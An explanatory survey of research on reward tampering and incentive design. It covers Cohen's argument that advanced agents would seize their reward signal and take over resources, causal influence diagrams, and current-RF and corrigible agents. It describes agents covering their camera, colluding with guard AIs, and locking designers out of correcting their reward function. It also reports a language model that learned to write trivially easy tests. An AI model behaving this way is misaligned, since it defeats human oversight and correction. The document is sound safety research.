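# Agent designs meant to remove the incentive to interfere with reward

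## The argument that reward-seeking agents interfere with their reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The designers try to make reward high when the agent does what they want, such as winning at Go or driving a car safely. The agent does not know at first how its actions affect its rewards, so it has to learn this from experience.

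In an article for The Conversation, the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. A doctor who settles on one treatment early may choose the worse one, but continuing to compare them means giving some patients the worse one. Artificial agents face the same trade-off between learning where reward comes from and collecting it.

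Reward always reaches an agent through some physical process. For example, someone presses a key, or a camera reads a display, and a memory cell in the agent's computer takes a new value. An agent that gained control of this process could give itself high reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage. This is called reward intervention, reward tampering or wireheading. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this, and that people would probably not survive it. They also discussed several kinds of agent that might behave differently. Each of these designs would work by blocking a particular step of the argument.

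### Policies, world-models and updating

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) formally defines policies and world-models. The history is every action, observation and reward so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. A world-model takes the history and a next action, and gives a probability for each observation and reward that might follow. It need not contain anything a person would recognize as a picture of the world. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes world-models more plainly, as answers to the question of how actions cause rewards.

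A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of world-models and gives each one, ν, a prior weight w(ν). The weights are positive and sum to one. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′)

Here P(h | ν) is the probability that model ν assigned to the observations and rewards the agent received, given the actions it took. The denominator sums over all the models in the collection and only rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over its horizon, the period of future time in which it counts reward.

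The formula implies that if two models gave the same probability to everything that has happened, the ratio of their weights is the same as at the start. If one model starts with nine times the weight of the other and both give the same probabilities to a million observations, the ratio is still nine to one. Only an event to which they gave different probabilities can change the ratio. If one model gave that event a probability of zero, a single occurrence eliminates that model.

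The 2021 paper also contains an earlier, more abstract version of the argument, about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer could simulate. One of these is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain machine. If that is how the designers deliver reward, the hypothesis is true, and evidence will tend to raise its weight until it dominates. If any policy would seize control of the key, AIXI would find it and follow it. Nobody can build AIXI. The 2022 argument is instead about what an agent would have to be like for the same thing to happen, and "sufficiently advanced" there means capable enough to take over the world if it aimed to. Cohen does not claim that agents of merely human ability would behave this way.

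### The magic box

Most worries about reward begin with designers measuring the wrong thing. Cohen and his coauthors set that worry aside with a thought experiment, which Cohen explains at length in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the number on the box is always correct, the agent can't raise it without improving the world.

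The agent has to infer where its reward comes from. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays. Cohen calls this the distal model, because it places the source of reward out in the world, far from the agent's own computation. Another hypothesis, the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera records. Up to now the camera has always had a clear view of the box. When the box displayed 0.6, the camera recorded 0.6 and the agent received a reward of 0.6. Both models therefore predicted every past reward perfectly, and no amount of this data can change any initial preference the agent had for one over the other.

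Suppose the agent puts a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera, while the box still shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera records the paper, the program reads the 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The agent has now learned from a sound experiment that the distal model does not correctly predict its rewards.

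No other experiment would favor the distal model, because every reward the agent receives must arrive as a signal. When the signal doesn't match the state of the world, the reward still matches the signal. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to tell the message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers, and "no observation can refute that". The agent could refine the proximal model, which has many versions, including one in which reward equals the number that travels down the wire behind the camera. An agent that tampered with the wire might replace the camera hypothesis with the wire hypothesis, but this moves it further from what the designers intended.

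The argument does not depend on the box. In the Oxford example, the agent receives reward when its camera detects a human smile, and the equivalent of the sheet of paper is a printed photograph of a smiling face glued to the lens. The argument also applies if a person types in how satisfied they are, with the keyboard in place of the camera.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen explains that the agent starts out unsure whether reward is the supervisor's hopes or the physical signal. If it became convinced of the distal model in the magic-box case, it would try to make the world good, though Cohen concedes in the interview that it might still gather power to make sure of that. The problem arises when the agent has reason to test which model is correct.

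### The six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions to get from two models that fit the data equally well to an agent that intervenes in its reward. Cohen numbers and discusses them in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They concern an agent that plans over the long term, toward a goal it has to learn, in an environment it does not know in advance.

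Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at thinking of possible causes of the depression and what might relieve it. Another example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what brings reward. If people can think of the proximal model, an agent this good at forming hypotheses will think of it too.

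Considering both models would be harmless if the agent never tried to find out which was right. Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent understands the benefits and downsides of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. A rational agent runs the test if the two hypotheses are comparably likely, the test has little downside, and there is a long future in which to use the answer. It doesn't run the test if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and it cares only about its next five rewards. Cohen insists on listing this as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it.

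Assumption 3 rules out an overwhelming prior bias toward the distal model. The agent can consider the proximal model less likely, as long as it doesn't dismiss it as too improbable to be worth checking. An agent that had only ever encountered chess might well dismiss it, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. But if an agent works in the real world and already has to model computers, cameras and people to do its job, the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera adds very little complexity.

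One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the bias in: the designers could hold up a sheet of paper a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this is also a physical signal. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the proximal model becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data as well as the old version fitted the old data. The new version is somewhat more complicated, though, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough such complications could lead the agent to discard the proximal model.

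Assumption 4 is that the agent can run experiments that separate the two models, and that it would lose little by running them under either model. In the sheet-of-paper example, the agent covers the camera with a paper that has a 1 on it. This brings the maximum reward at once if the proximal model is right. If the distal model is right, the reward doesn't change, and the agent loses only the effort.

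The reward lost by running the test matters less the longer the agent's horizon. As an invented example, suppose the agent currently receives a reward of 0.6 per step, gives the proximal model a weight of one in a thousand, and would lose one step's reward by running the test. If the proximal model is true, controlling the camera would raise the reward to 1 on every later step. Weighted by one thousandth, that gain of 0.4 is 0.0004 per step in expectation, so it takes 1,500 steps to make up for the lost 0.6. An agent that counts the next million rewards should therefore run the test, but one that counts only the next five should not. For the same reason, Cohen's argument in the forum comment does not need the two models to be equally plausible. Even if the intended model is much more likely, the proximal one is still worth testing "just in case" when the test sacrifices little reward and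 the horizon is long.

Given these four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment, drops the distal model and tries to maximize the signal. The last two assumptions concern whether it can gain permanent control of the signal. Assumption 5 is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. The range need not look very rich. For example, an agent that can only display text may still be able to persuade someone to run a program that acts in the world on its behalf.

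People would presumably resist. Under assumption 6, a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in a game if winning is possible. Here, the game is a contest over resources and infrastructure. The agent tries to gain lasting control of its reward, while people try to keep the ability to switch the agent off and enough energy to grow food.

Cohen thinks that recruiting other artificial agents as guards would not offset the agent's advantage over people if the guards also maximize a learned reward and satisfy the first four assumptions. A guard no more capable than the people employing it would add little. A much more capable guard would take over its own reward if it saw how. The guarded agent could offer to arrange this for both of them, and the guard would have no reason to decline maximal reward. On this view, a guard about as strong as the agent would not help people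 much either, because the two could exclude people and protect both reward signals using far fewer resources than they would lose in a conflict.

### Why the signal is never secure enough

The agent could keep a 1 in front of the camera for an afternoon with a sheet of paper and some tape. But it maximizes reward over its whole future, and the people who built it would notice the paper and take it down, or shut the agent off. Subtler tampering has the same problem. Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent would not just rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. He answered that an agent that did only this would still expect people to shut it down the next day. The agent would therefore expect more reward from a plan that first removes people's ability to intervene.

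The agent would then have to protect its reward from the remaining hazards. The Conversation article mentions asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, and using more energy can always add a little more protection against each. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent whose chance of losing maximal reward at some time in the next million years is already only one in a million, but which could reduce it to one in ten million with further effort. If a failure would make the agent lose the whole million years of maximal reward, the reduction is worth nine tenths of a year of maximal reward in expectation. An agent that maximizes expected reward will therefore make the effort, even though the improvement looks negligible to a person.

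The sum of future rewards includes no penalty for using energy, even though people feel that using it is a loss. The agent therefore does better to put a joule into a comet defense, which raises its expected reward by a tiny amount, than into growing wheat for people, which doesn't raise it at all. The gain from extra protection may keep shrinking, but it stays above zero. Cohen points out that counting average reward instead of total reward makes no difference, because the same actions still rank highest. This is why a harmless-sounding preoccupation with a camera leads to competition for everything people live on. The argument needs an agent with a long horizon because extra protection soon stops mattering over a short one.

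### What an escape has to do

Many safety measures make reward intervention harder without making it less attractive to the agent. Requiring a person to approve each action, for example, doesn't reduce what the agent would gain from taking control. According to Cohen's essay, this requirement would also do almost nothing to stop a very advanced agent, because any workable plan for gaining power already had to consist of actions that aroused no suspicion.

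To escape the argument, a design must either make one of the six assumptions false or avoid using the kind of agent they describe, one that maximizes a goal it learns from observations. A program that imitates people does not maximize such a goal, and if designers could write the goal directly into the agent, there would be no signal about the goal to seize. Escaping the argument does not prove that a design is safe. Cohen allows, for example, that an agent with no incentive to gain power might seek it anyway because its training produced a flawed policy.

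Cohen (2026) names pessimism, imitation of people and myopia as solutions in *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of a March 2026 talk, but adds that they appear to reduce what a system can do.

Current-RF optimization, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, fits the scheme awkwardly. The agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, and they hold that such an agent avoids tampering with the function. Cohen objects that it would still tamper with the observations the function takes as input.

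In the table, pairings with a numbered assumption are Cohen's, from the essay and the interview. Pairings marked "author's reading" are not stated in any source and are based on how the design works.

| Design | How it works | Step it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimizer | Scores futures with its present reward function | That the agent maximizes whatever reward a later function would give (author's reading) |
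| Agent with a known goal | Has its goal and the rules of its world written into the program | That the agent must learn its goal (author's reading) |
| Agent confined to a toy world such as chess | Has never had to model anything outside the game | 3, no overwhelming bias toward the distal model |
| Agent that infers its goal from people | Works out what people want from what they do | Possibly 3; otherwise none |
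| Agent that stops seeing its reward | Goes on maximizing the reward it would have received | 4, cheap experiments: no test remains |
| Boxed agent | Shares a sealed room with its operator and counts reward only until the operator leaves | 5, an action space rich enough for intervention |
| Short-horizon agent | Counts only the next few rewards | 4, cheap experiments |
| Imitator | Acts as a person would act | That the agent maximizes a learned goal (author's reading) |
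| Quantilizer | Samples from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions | 2, rational planning under uncertainty |
| Reward-seeking agent held close to an imitator | Pursues reward but pays a penalty for departing from the imitator | Possibly 2 |
| Pessimistic agent | Plans for the worst case among its plausible world-models | 2, rational planning under uncertainty |

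## Causal diagrams as a test for the incentive to tamper

Cohen's argument depends on whether an agent would gain anything by interfering with its reward. For the magic box, the example with the sheet of paper shows that it would. A real design has more parts, and an informal argument can easily overlook one. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford developed a test that instead uses a diagram of the agent's situation. The cases for current-RF optimization and for the boxed agent both rely on such diagrams.

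### Nodes, arrows and paths

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes, which represent variables, and arrows that never form a cycle. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use squares for decision nodes (the agent's choices), diamonds for utility nodes (the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes) and circles for chance nodes (everything else). A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first variable may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses. The agent's policy can depend only on variables with such a link.

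The diagram contains no numbers. A full model adds a rule for each chance and utility node. The rule gives the node's value, or the probabilities of its values, from the nodes with arrows into it. Many models can fit the same diagram.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive for problems with one decision. Roughly, the agent has one over a variable X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. For the exact definition, let o be what the agent observes, and let X_d be the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen action d. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some action d for which

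E[U with X replaced by X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Everything except X and whatever X affects still responds to the agent's actual action, so the comparison isolates the part of the utility that the action produces through X.

We can rule out an incentive without computing these expectations. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision to X and on to a utility node.

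### The magic box in four nodes

The diagram for the magic box needs four nodes: the agent's action, the number on the box, the camera's view (clear or covered) and the reward. The action has an arrow to the number, because the agent can improve the world, and an arrow to the view, because it can hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera. The number and the view each have an arrow to the reward. Two paths therefore lead from the action to the reward, one through the number and one through the view, and the path through the view is the one for tampering.

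The table gives invented values for two actions. The last column shows the case where the diagram has no arrow from view to reward, and the agent scores every action as if the camera had a clear view.

| Action | Number on the box | Camera's view | Ordinary reward | Score with the arrow cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the world | 0.8 | Clear | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hold up a 1 | 0.6 | Covered | 1 | 0.6 |

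The ordinary agent holds up the paper and receives a reward of 1. The test for an incentive over the view keeps this action but gives the view the value it would have had under the other action. The camera then sees the 0.6 on the box and the reward drops from 1 to 0.6, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the view. When the same test is applied to the number, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 with the paper still in place leaves the reward at 1. In this model, the agent therefore has no incentive to improve the world, even though a path in the diagram runs through the number.

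With the arrow cut, the agent's best action is to improve the world, which scores 0.8. Swapping in a covered view changes nothing, so the incentive to tamper is gone. Swapping in the lower number reduces the score to 0.6, so the agent now has an incentive to control the number on the box.

Cutting the arrow from action to view, by putting the camera where the agent can't reach it, would break the same path. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defenses. Cutting the other arrow instead removes the agent's incentive to cover the camera, even though it still can.

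The choice of nodes matters too. Suppose the third node were the number the camera records, with an arrow to it from the number on the box. Cutting the arrow from the action to the recorded number would still leave a path from the action through the box and the recorded number to the reward. The agent would have an incentive to control the recorded number, but only by improving the world. To detect tampering, a diagram needs a separate node for the part of the reward process that the agent should leave alone.

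### What soundness and completeness mean

The criterion is sound, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that exists. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give a short proof in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, then either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility. In the first case, X_d equals X, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. In the second case, the replacement can change X but not the utility. Either way, the two expectations are equal.

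Completeness is the converse. If the path exists, then at least one model that fits the diagram contains the incentive, but not every such model has to. The proof constructs one that does. In a simple example, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the utility depends entirely on X and X depends entirely on the decision. No test that uses only the arrows could therefore do better. As Carey (2024) puts it in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, the criteria rule out incentives from the graphical structure "whenever possible".

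A path in the diagram does not always mean there is an incentive. In the first model above, the number on the box had a path but no incentive. Everitt and colleagues mention another exception, in which the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. A diagram alone can show that an incentive is absent, but showing that one is present also requires the model's numerical values.

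### Scoring an action along some paths only

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the criterion into a recipe for training. They call part of an agent's surroundings delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to damage it by deliberate action. A person's political views are one example, and the machinery that computes an agent's reward is another. The designers pick a default action and estimate how the delicate variables Z would develop after it. They then score each candidate action a by

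E[U if the agent takes a, with Z held at its values under the default action]

Those values do not depend on a, so the objective has no path from the action through Z to the utility. If Z is the reward function and the designers hold it at its present value, the result is current-RF optimization.

In their small example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person would still be standing there after a push, so it treats the short route as blocked and takes the long one.

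The path-specific agent does not try to keep the person where they are. If they fall into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The researchers regard such adaptability as desirable in many cases, but it also means the agent has no motive to avoid or repair the accident.

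Putting the objective into practice requires a counterfactual estimate of path-specific effects. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't determine these effects, except within a single time step. Designers can compute them in a simulation or approximate them with further assumptions about how the variables depend on each other.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent can change a variable, even disastrously, without gaining anything by the change. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Ordinary training favored systems that made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific training, which removes the incentive to change tastes, slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Even random recommendations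 caused some drift, because showing people articles was enough to change their tastes. Removing the incentive therefore keeps a delicate variable safe only if the variable is also what the paper calls stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a reward function's implementation may be stable, since designers can isolate it. This seems plausible for tampering, because an agent is unlikely to rewrite its own reward function by accident, whereas a recommender shifts users' tastes just by doing its job. Stability is hard to prove, though, and the likelihood of such an accident depends on how much the agent is doing in the world.

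Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game in which an AI picks opponents for new players in order to sell them weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. The designers try to remove the incentive to change the player's ranking of the weapons by having the AI predict purchases as if that ranking had not changed. But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace. The changed ranking and the new skill always occur together in the AI's data, so the AI can't tell from the data whether people buy maces because they overrate them or because they have learned to use them. If it adopted the second explanation, it would predict a mace sale even with the ranking held fixed, and would still choose the opponent with the mace.

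In reply, the *Agent Incentives* researchers agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not safe from influence. They had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish subgoals from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than side effects, because the AI could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the ranking. The distal and proximal models pose the same problem, because past data isn't enough to distinguish them either.

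A commenter on the same post gave a case where removing the incentive does help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a reader who ignores a link leaves. Readers follow a link to a cat post half the time. They follow a first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but readers who follow it become so fond of pandas that they follow all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring two clicks on average, while five cat posts bring about one. An agent that ignores its effect on opinion expects only about 0.7 clicks from five panda posts, so it chooses cat posts.

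Ruling out any influence requires the stricter condition that the diagram has no directed path from the decision to the variable. Carey's thesis has a separate concept for influence of any kind, the impact incentive, which covers side effects as well as means to an end. Few variables that matter to people would pass this test if the agent acts in the same world as they do.

### Errors in the diagram

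The criterion assumes that if the diagram has no arrow between two variables, neither directly affects the other. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in one of the field's examples. *Agent Incentives* had proposed a recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of real clicks. The diagram of this design has no path through the user's later, influenced opinions, so the criterion finds no incentive to influence them.

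Kenton and colleagues argue that the original conclusion depends on how engineers obtain the predictions. If they fit the predictor to past clicks, as is common, it already reflects how certain content shifts people's opinions. If people reacted differently, the predictor would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. In that sense the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. If engineers obtained the predictions by some other procedure, the original conclusion could stand. The same diagram fits both cases, which, Kenton and colleagues write, "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They conclude that the analysis is trustworthy only when the rules behind the chance and utility nodes do not depend on one another.

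Their second example is a common kind of reinforcement learner with two parts. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility, contains no incentive to control the state of the world or the reward. Yet the whole system tries to influence both. The criterion covers only single-agent diagrams, so it doesn't apply if the actor is drawn as a second agent. A coarser diagram that combines the actor and critic into one agent does show both incentives.

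To avoid such mistakes, Kenton and colleagues propose to identify the agents by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice steps left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by stepping right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it steps left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

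The method varies one rule at a time and records which other rules change in response. It also separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese, which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

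The procedure has limited use as a safeguard. It works only with the variables the experimenters list, and if the true utility is missing from the list, it labels that utility's direct causes as the goal. For a very capable agent, the informative experiment would be to change what the agent gains by seizing its reward and see whether its behavior changes, which would be reckless outside a simulation.

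### The agent behind the diagram

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the criterion applies to the model for which the agent's policy is optimal, so a diagram that is correct about the world can still be the wrong one for the agent. An agent that learns where its reward comes from plans with the world-model it has learned. The designers of the magic box could use the distal model, in which reward depends only on the number displayed, and find no path through the camera. But if the agent had come to favor the proximal model, it would be planning with a model that contains that path. The diagram doesn't show which model the agent will learn, so it can't replace Cohen's first four assumptions. The claim that a design removes an arrow is more convincing if the program scores imagined futures by a fixed rule than if the agent has to infer the rule from a signal.

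The criterion also assumes that the agent maximizes the stated utility, but training may not produce such an agent. Kenton and colleagues classify the training process of a typical reinforcement learner as an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't classify the finished policy as an agent, because it no longer adapts. The trained system may therefore still act as if it had an incentive that was absent from training. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter similarly warn that a good diagram does not ensure good behavior from their boxed agent.

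Language models fit the assumption only loosely. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their abilities to pursue an assigned goal, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A path in the diagram may therefore overstate how hard such a model would work to tamper. But a missing path is also less reassuring, because the model may be pursuing something other than the utility in the diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) offers a partial check by measuring how goal-directed a system's behavior is toward a given utility function or a whole class of them.

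### Several decisions and trained language models

Tampering usually takes more than one step, but the 2021 theorem covers only a single decision. Farquhar and colleagues work around this by fixing the policy the agent expects to follow later and analyzing only its present choice. Everitt and colleagues add that if a variable affects utility only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative, as when a robot wipes its lens to see where it is going.

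Van Merwijk and colleagues (2022) extended completeness to diagrams with several decisions for a related question, whether an observation is worth having. Their proof, in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, covers diagrams in which earlier choices and observations hold no relevant information that the agent lacks at a later decision. They left instrumental control incentives to future work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) takes a step toward covering diagrams in which the agent can lack relevant earlier information, for example because it forgets.

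Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the criterion to multi-step training and then tested language models. Their method, MONA, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. They use the diagram to prove that an ordinary learner has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA learner has none beyond the current step. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests but much better on high-quality held-out tests.

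The same diagram shows that the method leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives the approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also say that their method removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model that developers have given a "character" by other means might still tamper over several steps.

Other recent work applies the diagrams, or the idea behind them, to trained language models. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task before acting and revises it as it goes. This may help the agent notice harmful consequences, but the diagram it writes need not match what determines its behavior. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests behavior directly. The benchmark places an agent in a simulated workplace and includes two versions of a task in which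 a shortcut is permitted. The shortcut helps complete the task in one version and is useless in the other. If a model takes the shortcut more often when it helps, the shortcut's usefulness for the task is affecting the model's behavior.

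## Agents that judge futures by their current reward function

Current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function) leaves an agent able to tamper with its reward function but removes what it would gain by doing so. Everitt and colleagues write the reward in a state S as R(S; Θ). R is a fixed formula, and Θ stands for parameters that the agent may be able to alter, such as numbers stored on a computer within its reach. In their main example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

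Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so they set Θ_diamond to 1 and Θ_rock to −1. But each parameter also has a square on the grid, and its value switches between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on that square. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by switching Θ_rock to 1 and filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds.

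At time t, an ordinary agent that plans until step m looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_{t+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

A current-RF agent uses today's parameters throughout:

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t)

Θ_t is already fixed when the agent chooses, so no action can change it. In the diagram of this agent's situation, the later parameters have no arrow to the rewards the agent counts. They can affect those rewards only by changing what the agent does later.

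### Ten steps with rocks and diamonds

Suppose the agent has ten steps and receives reward for each item when it collects it. It can collect one diamond per step, or it can spend two steps walking to the rock parameter and flipping it, then collect three rocks per step for the remaining eight.

| Plan | Items collected | Ordinary agent's score | Current-RF agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect diamonds | 10 diamonds | 10 | 10 |
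| Flip the parameter, then collect rocks | 24 rocks | 24 | −24 |
| Flip the parameter, then collect diamonds | 8 diamonds | 8 | 8 |

The ordinary agent tampers because 24 is more than 10. The current-RF agent may foresee the same events, including the 24 points the altered program would award, but it still counts each rock as −1, so it collects diamonds. The last row shows that flipping the parameter has no value in itself to this agent and wastes two steps.

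Making the agent more capable doesn't reverse this result. If it could collect a thousand rocks per step, tampering would be worth 8,000 to the ordinary agent and −8,000 to the current-RF agent. This is the current-RF design's main advantage over locks and encryption.

The result rests on two assumptions. The present reward function must not assign value to having a particular reward function later, and the parameters must not affect the rest of the world except through the agent's own actions. The second assumption can fail if others can read the agent's program. An agent might then change its reward function to become a more trustworthy contract partner, and so collect more diamonds.

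### Two ways to predict later choices

A current-RF agent chooses each action using the reward parameters in force at that step. If those parameters change, so does its aim. It might carry rocks into the goal area for a while and then start carrying them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two ways for an agent to deal with it.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will follow whatever reward function is then in force. It plans backwards, working out the best final action for every possible state and parameter setting, then the best action one step earlier given those final choices, and so on to the present. It always scores futures with its current reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will also use its current reward function to choose all its later actions.

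The two agents behave differently if the rock parameter lies on the shortest path to the diamonds. If crossing its square takes one step and walking around it takes three, the TI-ignoring agent expects nine diamonds from crossing and seven from the detour, so it crosses and flips the parameter. At the next step it reads its new reward function and collects 27 rocks, which the original function would score as −27. The TI-considering agent foresees the 27 rocks and takes the detour. Only the TI-considering agent has a reason to protect its reward function from accidents and hostile outsiders.

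The TI-considering agent has the same reason to protect its reward function from its designers. Suppose the designers plan to change the parameters after the fifth step because they now need rocks. The agent could spend its first step locking them out. Without the lock, it predicts five diamonds and then fifteen rocks, for a score of −10. With the lock, it predicts nine diamonds, so it locks the designers out. The TI-ignoring agent expects ten diamonds if it does nothing and nine if it builds the lock, so it leaves the designers alone.

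Everitt and colleagues call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. The TI-ignoring agent meets this standard. Strong corrigibility also requires an incentive to keep the user's means of correction working and to avoid actions that would be hard to reverse if the user later objected. The TI-ignoring agent has neither incentive. In one of their examples, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. Even if the agent knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function once it has made them, it starts the process because its current reward function rewards every diamond.

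Designers could try to make the reward function penalize such actions, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether anyone can specify this reliably in a complex environment. An agent that protects its reward function and also accepts correction would need to recognize which changes come from the user.

The choice between the two variants is easier if the agent learns its reward function from feedback while it works. In another version of the grid, an expert gives correct feedback, a fool approves of everything, and both chase the agent. At first, the TI-considering agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it and changes its reward function, the agent runs only from the other. If the fool catches it first, the agent keeps avoiding the expert.

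The TI-ignoring agent neither seeks nor avoids feedback. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the expert has already asked for diamonds, which the agent finds on a quarter of its attempts. An ordinary agent expects a reward of 0.5 from two attempts, but it can get a guaranteed reward of 1 by first asking the fool, who always answers "rock", and then picking up a rock. The TI-ignoring agent uses the expert's feedback to value that rock at 0, so it looks for diamonds. It is still vulnerable to bad feedback that it encounters by chance, so correct feedback has to be much more likely than bad feedback.

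Depending on the learning algorithm, designers may not get the variant they intended. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available behavior, may naturally ignore changes to the reward function. SARSA, a related algorithm that estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, may naturally take them into account.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to alter the goal itself. It proves that any goal that places no value on its own survival can be turned into one that accepts updates, and into one that permits interruption. If the world also responds to the old and new goals in the same way, except in how likely the goal is to survive, an agent with the new goal can behave optimally while acting in the world just as it would have with the old one. Like the second assumption above, this condition could fail if other people or machines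 treat an agent differently because of its goal.

### Earlier results on self-modifying agents

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. It judges usefulness by its current utility function, even when the change is to that function. A utility function scores histories, and reward is the special case in which the score is the last number received. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases expected value under its current utility function.

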